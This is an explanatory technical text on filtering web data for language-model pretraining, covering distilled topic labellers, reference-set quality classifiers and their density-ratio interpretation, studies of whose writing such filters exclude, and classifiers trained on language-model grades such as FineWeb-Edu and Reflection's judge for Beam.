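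Large language models are good at this kind of labelling but far too slow for the whole web. The large model behind Essential-Web's labels processes 1.4 documents per second on one graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, labelling all 23.6 billion documents would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours. Developers therefore use a method called distillation, in which the large model labels a sample and a much smaller model is trained on those labels and then labels the rest.

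WebOrganizer used the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as its large model. The prompt contained a page's text and address, the 24 categories and five worked examples of difficult cases. The researchers shuffled the categories each time so that the model wouldn't choose those near the top more often. They recorded the probability the model gave each category as a measure of its confidence. Their small model, with 140 million parameters, trained first on a million pages labelled by a smaller version of Llama and then on 80,000 labelled by the large model.

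On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small model chose the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. For the categories with the lowest agreement, the figures were 87.1% for topic and 80.5% for format. The confidence threshold excludes 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format, so agreement on all pages is probably lower. When Wettig and colleagues changed the order of the categories and examples, the large model repeated its own answers on 98% of the pages that met the threshold for topic and 97% for format.

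Essential AI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is how often two labellers agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of documents and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Essential AI's large model, Qwen2.5-32B, had 32 billion parameters, and its small one had half a billion. The company compared both with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random pages. The table gives the average kappa with those two models for some of the labels.

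| Label | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad subject, such as science | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Narrow subject, such as algebra | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Detailed page type | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Education level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Text extraction errors | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.74 | 0.71 |

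The small model's performance varies widely between labels. It matches the large model on subject and page type but is much worse at spotting extraction errors, so its label for those errors is unreliable. Surprisingly, it agrees with the stronger models on reasoning depth and technical correctness more than the large model, its teacher, does. This may be because training on millions of labels averages out some of the large model's random mistakes.

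All these figures measure agreement between models, not whether the labels are right. The difference matters little for a subject such as algebra, which is usually obvious from the text, but more for technical correctness, because several models might accept the same plausible error.

Essential AI also checked the subject label for mathematics against 42 sites that people had picked out as almost entirely about mathematics. In a new sample of 102.6 million documents, the small model labelled 97.6% of the pages from those sites as mathematics, but only 0.52% of the whole sample. A simple word-based classifier, which Essential AI hadn't tuned much, had to keep 47.9% of the documents in another sample to find a similar share of the sites' pages. The test doesn't measure how many of the pages labelled as mathematics are actually about mathematics.

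The small model labels about 70 documents per second on one GPU, 50 times as many as the large model. Shortening the answers from an average of 791 tokens to 51 made labelling ten times faster, and switching to the smaller model made it a further 3.6 times faster. Removing the instructions from the prompt, which the small model didn't need after training, made it a further 1.4 times faster. Labelling the whole corpus took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 GPUs.

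The resulting labels work best together with a quality score. Essential AI continued training a partly trained model on another 80 billion tokens and tested it on science and technology questions, where guessing scores about 25%. The model scored 27.7% with general web pages selected by the DCLM classifier. It scored 29.1% with pages selected by labels for technical subjects, suitable page types and reasoning, and 34.5% when the DCLM classifier was applied to those pages as well. The labels did less well for mathematics. On a test of school word problems, the model scored 21.3% with pages chosen by labels and 26.4% with FineMath, a mathematics dataset that other researchers had built with their own text extractor and classifiers.

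### Why labels come before quality filters

Parmar and colleagues labelled Common Crawl snapshots and found that homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents. Finance, law and science were among the rarest subjects, but science, health and law had some of the highest proportions of high-quality documents. A filter designed for typical web pages can therefore do the most damage to technical text, which is the hardest to replace.

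This is why Reflection sorted Beam's web pages by subject before filtering them. The pipeline checked each page's subject scores in a fixed order (mathematics, code, then other STEM) and put the page in the first group whose threshold it passed. A physics page with many equations could therefore be grouped under mathematics. Reflection improved the classifiers over several rounds, using pages where the classifiers' results differed from those of a larger judge model.

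Each group then had its own filtering rules. To find them, Reflection had judge models grade thousands of random documents per group from 0 to 4. It then searched for rules that removed mostly low-graded text, and measured the efficiency of a rule F as

e(F) = (average grade of kept text − average grade of all text)/share of tokens removed

If a rule removes a fifth of the tokens and raises the average grade from 1.5 to 1.7, its efficiency is 0.2/0.2, or 1. Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero. People looked at what each promising rule would delete before adopting it, and the search stopped when the remaining rules no longer raised the average grade enough to justify losing more text.

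The table shows how each group's size changed, in trillions of tokens. The third column shows what was left after near-copies were removed, and the fourth shows what was left after the quality classifiers were also applied. Reflection didn't use those classifiers for mathematics.

| Group | After sorting | After near-copies and rules | After quality classifiers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
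| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Other STEM | 6.91 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.82 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 7% |

The three technical groups made up 9% of the tokens at the start and 31% at the end. Much of this change came from the filtering rules, which removed 68% of the remaining tokens in the general English group but only 18% in code and 15% in other STEM.

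Reflection found that standard filters would delete 80–88% of its technical web text. This shows how much those filters disagree with Reflection's own rules, but not how much sorting improves Beam. Reflection used its own rules to choose the pages, so it isn't surprising that different rules would reject many of them. Measuring the benefit would take an ablation with and without the sorting step. The case for sorting first is still strong, because rules written for prose work so badly on code and mathematics.

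Sorting first also makes the subject classifiers more important. If they miss a technical page, it goes into the general English group, which has the strictest rules. If they label an ordinary page full of numbers as mathematics, it skips the quality classifier.

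## Classifiers trained on examples of good text

Subject labels help a developer find the chemistry pages in a crawl, but picking out the ones that explain chemistry well requires a quality score. One way to produce this score is to train a small model to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. The model then gives the highest scores to the pages that look most like the examples.

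The examples of good text, called the reference set, might be Wikipedia or a collection of books. The developer labels each of these documents 1, then draws a random sample of web pages of about the same size and labels each page 0. Nobody checks whether the pages labelled 0 are bad. A small model learns to predict the label from the text, and its output, a number between 0 and 1, becomes the quality score. The developer then scores the whole crawl and keeps the documents with the highest scores.

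Very simple models are good enough for this. fastText, a popular choice, classifies a document by its words and short phrases and ignores nearly everything about how they are arranged. A similar model in Gururangan and colleagues' replica of GPT-3's filter distinguished reference text from random web text with 91.7% accuracy.

### What the score measures

Suppose a text x turns up in the reference set with probability p_ref(x) and in the web sample with probability p_web(x). During training, the model pays a penalty of −log s if the text came from the reference set and −log(1 − s) if it came from the web, where s is the score it gave. With equal numbers of documents from both, the average penalty for this text is proportional to

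−p_ref(x) · log s − p_web(x) · log(1 − s)

The best score is the one that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p_ref(x)/s = p_web(x)/(1 − s), which rearranges to

s/(1 − s) = p_ref(x)/p_web(x)

The right-hand side is the density ratio, which is how many times as likely the text is in the reference set as on the web. If the text is three times as likely in the reference set, s is 0.75, because 0.75/0.25 = 3. If it is equally likely in both, s is 0.5.

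The score therefore depends on the web sample as much as on the reference set. A text can be typical of Wikipedia and still score only 0.5 if it is equally typical of the web.

The formula changes if the classes are unequal. With nine web pages for every reference document, the odds s/(1 − s) fall by a factor of nine, and text that scored 0.75 now scores 0.25. The ranking stays the same, so a developer who keeps the top tenth of documents would select the same ones, but a developer who keeps everything above 0.5 would select fewer. Good pages in the web sample also lower the scores of good text. If a tenth of the web were exactly like the reference set, no text could be more than ten times as likely in the reference set as in the web sample, and the highest possible score with equal classes would be 10/11, or 0.91.

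All of this describes an ideal classifier. A real classifier estimates the ratio from words and phrases, and it will use any difference that helps tell the two sets apart, whether or not the developer would consider it a sign of quality.

### From CCNet to GPT-3

An earlier method, *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux et al., 2019), used only the reference set. It trained small language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and measured the perplexity of web pages under them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each word was, on average, as hard as choosing between 50 equally likely words. Pages with low perplexity read like Wikipedia.

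The researchers split each language into three equal parts by perplexity. Word representations trained on the best English third scored 77.9% on analogy questions, those trained on the middle third 74.2%, and those trained on the worst third 62.0%. But the researchers didn't recommend deleting the worst third, because it contained good text with vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums.

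A perplexity filter ranks pages by something close to p_ref alone, while a classifier ranks them by p_ref divided by p_web, and the two rankings can differ a lot. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) ranked 50 subjects by their average score under a Wikipedia perplexity filter and under a classifier with Wikipedia as its reference set. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38. The perplexity ranking correlated much more strongly (0.86) with the ranking from a program that detects English.

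For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier with books, Wikipedia and popular web pages as its reference set, but no fixed threshold. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, the pipeline drew a random number for each document and kept the document if the number was larger than 1 − s. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and occasionally a large one. With OpenAI's setting of 9, the chance of drawing a number above t is (1 + t)^(−9), so the chance of keeping a document is

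(1 + 1 − s)^(−9) = (2 − s)^(−9)

A document with a score of 0.9 has a 42% chance of passing the filter (1.1^(−9)). At 0.5 the chance is 2.6%, and at 0.1 it is 0.3%. The filter is strict, but some text that looks nothing like a book or an encyclopedia still passes.

OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and ended with 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3%, though deduplication may account for part of the reduction. The same rule can keep a very different share with another classifier. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset, reports that the setting of 9 would have kept 6.0% of the documents. The developers chose a setting of 3, which kept 24%.

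Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested whether stricter filtering produces better models. Gao built six 40-gigabyte training sets using filter settings from 1 to 8, which discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tests rose and then fell. On almost every test, a less strict filter than the strictest one gave the best result.

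Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Mild filtering removes obvious junk, but severe filtering selects pages with the surface features of the reference set, which here was a collection of pages linked from Reddit. Gao checked this with a second classifier that measured how much of the kept text resembled novels. The share held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. If the first classifier had been measuring quality in general, the share should have risen, since junk doesn't look like a novel.

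### DataComp-LM and the choice of reference set

Researchers had trouble comparing filters because each group trained its models differently. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the DCLM project, held everything constant except the data. It provided 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, standard training settings for models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests. Its main measure, the core score, averages results on 22 of those tests and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

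They compared seven ways of selecting documents, using models with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Selection method | Core score |
|---|---|
| None beyond rules and deduplication | 27.5 |
| Keep pages that rank highly by incoming links | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model if the page is helpful | 28.6 |
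| Keep pages with low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Keep pages whose words are among a model's likely guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

fastText won, but by only 1 point over the runner-up, and Li and colleagues say they couldn't properly measure how much results vary between identical runs. The choice of reference set mattered more. The next table shows results for fastText classifiers at 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, the exam questions, guessing scores 25%.

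| Reference set | Share kept | Core score | MMLU | Score on all 53 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Instructions and Reddit explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Approximation of GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

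The instructions come from OpenHermes 2.5, an AI-generated dataset of requests and answers for training AI assistants. The explanations are popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. Together they made the best reference set, which beat Wikipedia by more than 5 points.

The traditional reference sets look even worse beside a dataset made without a quality classifier. RefinedWeb, which other researchers had made with only rules and deduplication, scored 36.9 at the same model size. That is higher than the filters based on Wikipedia and Reddit links, and 0.6 below the approximation of GPT-3's filter. The comparison is rough because RefinedWeb also uses a different text extractor, but it is consistent with Gao's result. Gao's reference set was also made of Reddit links, and accuracy fell when the filter discarded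 around nine tenths of the documents.

The most likely reason instructions and explanations worked best is that they resemble the benchmarks, most of which score answers to questions. Both parts of the reference set are full of questions with direct answers. Subject matter seems to explain less, since Wettig and colleagues got only about a third of this classifier's benefit by copying its mix of topics and formats.

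More worryingly, the classifier may pick out pages that contain the test questions. Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions and answers that they could find in the selected text and trained again. The score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gain. They also found that models trained on the selected text still improved from later training on instructions, which they might not have done if the selected text had only provided the same kind of training earlier.

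The 10% threshold was the best of the three for the core score and MMLU, though over all 53 tests 15% did just as well. It applies to documents that have already passed the rules and deduplication. The finished dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the original pool, so the pipeline is about as selective as GPT-3's. A strict threshold means running out of new text sooner, but Fang and colleagues found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that, with suitable training settings, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass over a dataset ten times larger.

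A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens that included some added code and mathematics, reached 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 66% with 6.6 times the compute. The 7-billion-parameter model was weaker at code and mathematics, which Li and colleagues attributed to their focus on language understanding.

The DCLM classifier may be part of that problem. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a method that has no reference set and instead picks documents unlike those already chosen. The classifier kept too few pages about code, and models trained on its selection were worse at predicting code. Separating technical pages first, as Reflection does, would avoid some of this loss.

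No public classifier has clearly replaced DCLM's. Ma and colleagues still call it "the prevailing quality filter", two years after its release. Later open projects have mostly added to it, as WebOrganizer did by applying quality scores within each topic and format. Its main competitors, such as FineWeb-Edu, are trained on a language model's grades, and which of these classifiers is best depends on the tests and the rest of the training mixture.

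### Can filtered web text beat the reference set?

The usual argument for these classifiers is that developers would train on the reference set alone if it were big enough, but it isn't, so they look for similar text on the web. OpenAI acted on this view when it trained GPT-3, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but using less than half of the filtered web text.

In some experiments, filtered web text has produced better models than curated sources have. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training data with Wikipedia, books, code and other curated sources. This raised the core score by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three weaker web datasets but lowered it by 1.2 points for their own filtered text. In 2019, Wenzek and colleagues found that a model trained on their Wikipedia-like web pages scored 85.0% on an English test of logical inference, while one trained on roughly the same amount of text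 from Wikipedia scored 82.8%.

In the Apple study *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) try to explain why. They built classifiers with five reference sets, used each classifier to filter a web corpus at various thresholds, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its loss on the reference set, a measure of how well it predicts the text it was supposed to imitate.

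Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but it dipped at the strictest settings when the reference set was mathematical web pages. The loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose again. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The exception was the classifier whose reference set was the ARC-Easy questions themselves, for which accuracy and loss both kept improving.

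The loss on the reference set is a reasonable way to measure similarity. If a model perfectly learned the distribution of the filtered text, its loss on the reference set would be

H(ref) + KL(ref ‖ filtered)

H(ref) is the entropy of the reference set, which measures how unpredictable its text is even for a perfect model. Filtering can't change it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A rising loss therefore suggests that the filtered text is becoming less like the reference set.

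The density ratio explains how this can happen. The classifier gives low scores to reference documents that look like ordinary web text, so a strict filter removes that kind of text from the web data even though the reference set contains a lot of it. Suppose the reference set is half explanations and half chat, while the web is 5% explanations, 35% chat and 60% spam. Explanations are then ten times as common in the reference set as on the web, but chat is only about 1.4 times as common. The table shows what happens as the filter becomes stricter. The loss measures only how well a model predicts which kind of text comes up.

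| Training text | Explanations | Chat | Spam | Loss on the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole web | 5% | 35% | 60% | 2.02 |
| Top 40% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 1.11 |
| Top 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Infinite |

A loose filter removes the spam and brings the text closer to the reference set. A strict filter also removes the chat, so a model trained on the remaining text predicts half of the reference set very poorly. That model may still do best on science questions, if explanations are what helps with them.

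Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They divided KnowledgePile, a reference set of knowledge-rich web pages, into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the highest-scoring part kept falling, while the loss on the lowest-scoring part rose sharply. The highest-scoring parts were also the most similar to ARC-Easy. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, but the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile didn't.

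They also tried resampling web text to match the whole reference set as closely as possible. When the reference set was OpenOrca, another instruction dataset, this gave a lower loss on the reference set than the classifier did, but worse benchmark results. This is the paper's best evidence that filtering doesn't work by making the training data resemble the reference set.

The mechanism accounts well for the rising loss. It doesn't explain the benchmark gains by itself, because the most distinctive part of a reference set, as measured by the density ratio, isn't necessarily the most useful. The most distinctive text was the most useful for KnowledgePile, at least for school science, but for the mathematical pages it was apparently too specialised.

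The paper's formula implies that, among the documents that pass the filter, the ones just above the threshold gain the most weight, so its description of the filter as putting more weight on reference documents that are far from the web is also slightly inaccurate. The table shows the same pattern, with explanations making up 12.5% of the text after the loose filter, though they are half of the reference set. The cut-off is what matters, because raising it removes whole kinds of text.

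The evidence that filtered data can beat the reference set is weaker. To get a reference set large enough to train on, the researchers took the top 20% of their web corpus according to a classifier trained on OpenOrca. They used this 20% as the reference set for a second classifier and kept its top 1%. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, and one trained on the 20% scored 50.1%. But both sets are filtered web text, and the paper had already found that stricter filters usually give better scores, so the stricter filter alone might explain the difference. Comparing the second classifier's top 1% with the first one's would have been more informative. The experiments with Wikipedia and other curated sources support the claim better because they used real reference material.

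The researchers end the paper by questioning whether these scores measure quality at all. They argue that a model trained on a cleaner set of documents may predict even a dirtier set better than a model trained on the dirtier set, because it learns faster. This mostly held when they made dirty text by scrambling words. It didn't hold for the classifier's rankings, where models trained on average-scoring documents predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%. They also found that one classifier gave short web pages high scores because OpenOrca's documents are short.

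They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad data, as the title says, but their results only partly support this. With most reference sets, accuracy kept rising as the filter cut into ordinary text. If the benefit came only from removing junk, accuracy should have leveled off once the junk was gone. Their other conclusion, that the method matches data to benchmarks, fits the evidence better.

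### Whose writing passes the filter

If the score is a density ratio, it favors people who write like those who wrote the reference set. Gururangan and colleagues point out that those writers are not a cross-section of the public. For example, Reddit users' links determined which web pages went into GPT-3's reference set, and in 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29.

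To measure the effect, the researchers collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School papers suit this because they vary widely in subject and location but are all one kind of writing, and because the census describes the area around each school. The researchers scored the articles with their replica of GPT-3's filter. They then analyzed the average scores of 968 schools using regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

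Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did those from larger schools. Each effect was small, but they add up. The average score was 0.01 higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. By these estimates, articles from a school in a fully urban county would score about 0.10 higher than those from a school in a fully rural county where homes cost half as much and the share of graduates is 40 points lower. Under GPT-3's rule, raising a document's score from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its chance of being kept from 2.6% to 4.8%.

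All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and subject had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05. Subject also had a large effect in 12,100 essays from an English exam. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored 0.67 higher than essays on the comparison question, but the examiners' grades had a correlation of just 0.12 with the filter's scores. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than the fan fiction the researchers used for comparison.

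Lucy and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation, and scored another random page from each site with ten filters. For the classifiers, they looked at which pages scored in the top and bottom tenths. If scores were unrelated to occupation, about 10% of each occupation's pages would fall in each tenth. The table shows the occupations or roles with the most extreme results for four reference sets.

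| Reference set | Largest share in the top tenth | Largest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mix | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

A page's subject again affected its score more than who wrote it. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. Nearly all the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. They found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. The clearest geographical bias came from the language detectors, which often gave low scores to English pages from Asia, partly because those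 pages contained local names or a second language.

Both studies looked at which text the filters remove, but neither trained a model on what was left, so they don't establish that such a model would serve home inspectors or rural teenagers any worse. Lucy and colleagues add that exclusion isn't always harmful, since some authors would prefer that AI companies didn't use their work. Their figures also can't be applied to the DCLM classifier, which has a completely different reference set.

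A developer can reply that the filter is meant to produce a better model, not to represent writers fairly, and that benchmark gains justify it. This argument is strong for the DCLM classifier, which yields large gains with far less compute. It is much weaker for GPT-3's filter, the one the critics studied. In the DataComp-LM experiments, a model trained on data selected using an approximation of GPT-3's reference set did barely better than one trained on data filtered by RefinedWeb's simple rules, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing.

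The reply also depends on the benchmarks covering what users need. Developers pick reference sets because they raise benchmark scores, so developers can't use those scores to find out what the benchmarks leave out. In Gao's experiment, even the best settings differed from one test to the next, which shows how much a set of benchmarks can miss. To find out whether losing quilters' and home inspectors' pages matters, someone would have to train models with and without those pages and compare their answers to questions about quilts and houses.

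## Classifiers trained on grades given by a language model

A classifier trained on examples learns what counts as quality from the texts the developer picked. A developer who wants clear explanations has to find a large collection of them, and the classifier may instead learn something else they have in common, such as being short. A more direct method is to write a rubric describing a good document and have a large language model grade pages against it.

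Large models are too slow to grade the whole web, so developers use distillation, as they do for topic labels. A large model, called the judge, grades a sample of perhaps half a million pages, and a small classifier learns to predict the judge's grades.

The judge's grades may not reflect what the developer wanted, and the classifier may not reproduce those grades. Even if neither problem occurs, the pages with high grades may not be the ones that improve a model, and the developer can only find out by training one.

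### FineWeb-Edu

The best-known dataset made this way is FineWeb-Edu. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, describe it in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already filtered their data with similar classifiers, which they hadn't released.

The starting point was FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, cleaned with rules and deduplicated. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 graded 460,000 random pages from one snapshot for educational value. The rubric adds points one at a time, up to five.

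| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements |
| 2 | Some educational content, though it may be superficial or badly organised |
| 3 | Coherent text that introduces concepts from the school curriculum |
| 4 | Clear, focused text like a textbook chapter, at grade-school level |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material, easy to follow and free of anything irrelevant or too complex |

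Penedo and colleagues required the judge to justify its score in up to 100 words before giving it. They also tried asking for a single rating from predefined categories, but the additive scale worked better. Early on, they worried that the judge would favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so they instructed it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Taken literally, this instruction prevents even an excellent university lecture on quantum mechanics from earning the fourth or fifth point.

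The classifier uses an existing embedding model with 110 million parameters to turn the page into a list of numbers that summarises its content. A linear regression then predicts the grade from a weighted sum of these numbers. Penedo and colleagues trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the graded pages, and kept the other 50,000 for testing. The embedding model can process at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so the score for a long page may depend mostly on its opening.

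They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or more. On the test pages, the classifier's decisions had an F1 score of 82% when compared with the judge's. F1 combines precision (the share of kept pages that the judge also graded 3 or more) with recall (the share of the judge's 3-or-more pages that the classifier kept):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall)

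If precision and recall were both 82%, the judge would have rejected 18% of the pages the classifier kept, and the classifier would have missed 18% of the pages the judge accepted. That is a lot of disagreement for a filter, but scoring all 15 trillion tokens took only 6,000 GPU-hours. For comparison, Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 newer GPUs for almost four weeks.

The filter removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens, which make up FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on the ARC science questions. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion.

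Tests of everyday common sense didn't benefit in the same way. In its blog post on the dataset, Hugging Face reports slightly worse results on HellaSwag in the long training run. It compared thresholds in shorter runs of 8 billion tokens. Keeping only pages with scores above 3 further improved results on knowledge and reasoning, but made results much worse on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which asks how to do practical things with ordinary objects. A threshold of 3 was a compromise between the two kinds of test. The company also released a 5.4-trillion-token version with a threshold of 2, because it performed well too and kept four times as much text.

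Changes in subject matter help explain this pattern. Pages about education, history and culture became more common, while pages about business, entertainment, travel and real estate became rarer. Penedo and colleagues also found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on FineWeb, which were better at predicting Reddit, Twitter and general web pages. These results fit Wettig and colleagues' finding that copying FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats reproduces most of its benefit.

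### Asking a model directly, and asking more questions

A developer with enough computing power can skip the small classifier. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called Ask-LLM, in which a language model reads every document and judges whether it contains an "informative signal" for pretraining a large language model. According to the prompt, an informative text should be well formatted, contain some usable knowledge of the world and have no harmful, racist or sexist content. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes", which gives a finer ranking than a whole number from 0 to 5.

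The researchers used 22 methods to select between 10% and 80% of C4, an older web dataset of 184 billion tokens. They trained models with 60 million and 800 million parameters, each for 524 billion tokens. Training on the full dataset therefore took almost three passes, and training on a tenth of it took about 28.

Models trained on Ask-LLM's selection consistently beat models trained on all of C4, even when the selection left out 90% of the documents. Extrapolating over many tests, the researchers estimated that an 800-million-parameter model trained this way did about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have done on the full dataset. With 60% of the data, the larger model reached its results up to 70% faster on one set of language-understanding tests and 50% faster on another. Methods that chose documents only for variety often matched the full dataset but didn't beat it.

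Sachdeva and colleagues also looked at pages on which Ask-LLM and perplexity filters disagreed. Perplexity filters tended to keep questions without answers and text that repeated common phrases, because both are easy to predict. They tended to reject pages on niche subjects with unusual vocabulary, such as a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester. Ask-LLM can avoid these mistakes because it scores a page on its content.

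The prompt combines usefulness and safety in one score. A low score might mean that a page is badly formatted, uninformative or racist, and the developer can't tell which. FineWeb-Edu's rubric has a similar problem because it combines subject, clarity and school level in one score.

Other researchers have therefore divided quality into separate criteria. DataMan grades documents on 14 criteria, and Meta-rater scores them on four and learns how much weight to give each. Separate grades let a developer change the weights later without regrading the documents. But adding criteria doesn't always help, because many of them overlap. A well-organised page is usually readable as well, so a separate grade for readability may add little.

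Developers can also combine several classifiers that measure roughly the same thing. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues argue that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a model like Llama 3.1 that trains on 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's dataset uses a combination of classifiers, fewer heuristic filters and text rephrased by a language model. When classifiers make different mistakes, a good page that one underrates can still be kept because another scores it highly. This helps less when the classifiers are similar, and two of NVIDIA's use the same embedding model as FineWeb-Edu but are trained on grades from different language models.

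### Beam's judge and classifiers

Reflection considered using DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's classifier for Beam, but neither agreed well with the company's own judgements of quality. Beam's training repeats better documents more often, so the classifier also had to rank documents reliably over the whole range of scores, not just separate them at a cut-off.

The company began with a small, hand-picked test set of web pages that were likely to fool a classifier but whose quality was clear to a human reader, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects. A strong language model with a handwritten prompt then judged each page good or bad. The final version of this judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 against the human labels, which would mean agreement on 91% of pages if half were good and the judge approved half.

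The figure may slightly overstate the judge's performance. Reflection tuned the prompt "primarily" on other examples to avoid overfitting to the test set, which suggests that the test set also had some influence.

The judge then labelled several hundred thousand documents from a sample of 522 million. FineWeb-Edu's graded pages were a random sample, but most random web pages are poor and many share the same few formats, so a classifier trained on them gets few examples of anything else. Reflection started with the natural mix and added more documents in rare formats and more that an older classifier had given middling or high scores. Those documents are difficult to rank against each other.

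Reflection trained two classifiers on these labels, a fastText model and a stronger small model that it doesn't describe. It compared them with the two public classifiers in three tests:

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's fastText model | Reflection's stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the judge's labels (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
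| Ranking about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good page gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it suits a classifier used to rank pages. Spearman's coefficient is the rank correlation, here between the classifier's scores and a ranking that another judge model produced by comparing pages in pairs. With about 100 pages, DCLM's coefficient of 0.017 is indistinguishable from no correlation.

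These tests favour Reflection's classifiers, especially the first, because both learned from the same judge that supplied the correct answers. The hand-picked pages are a fairer test, since people labelled them, but they still follow Reflection's idea of quality. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did little better than guessing on them, but it was designed to measure educational value and may still do that well. A well-written page about a taboo subject, for example, can be good by Reflection's standard but of no use for teaching in a primary school.

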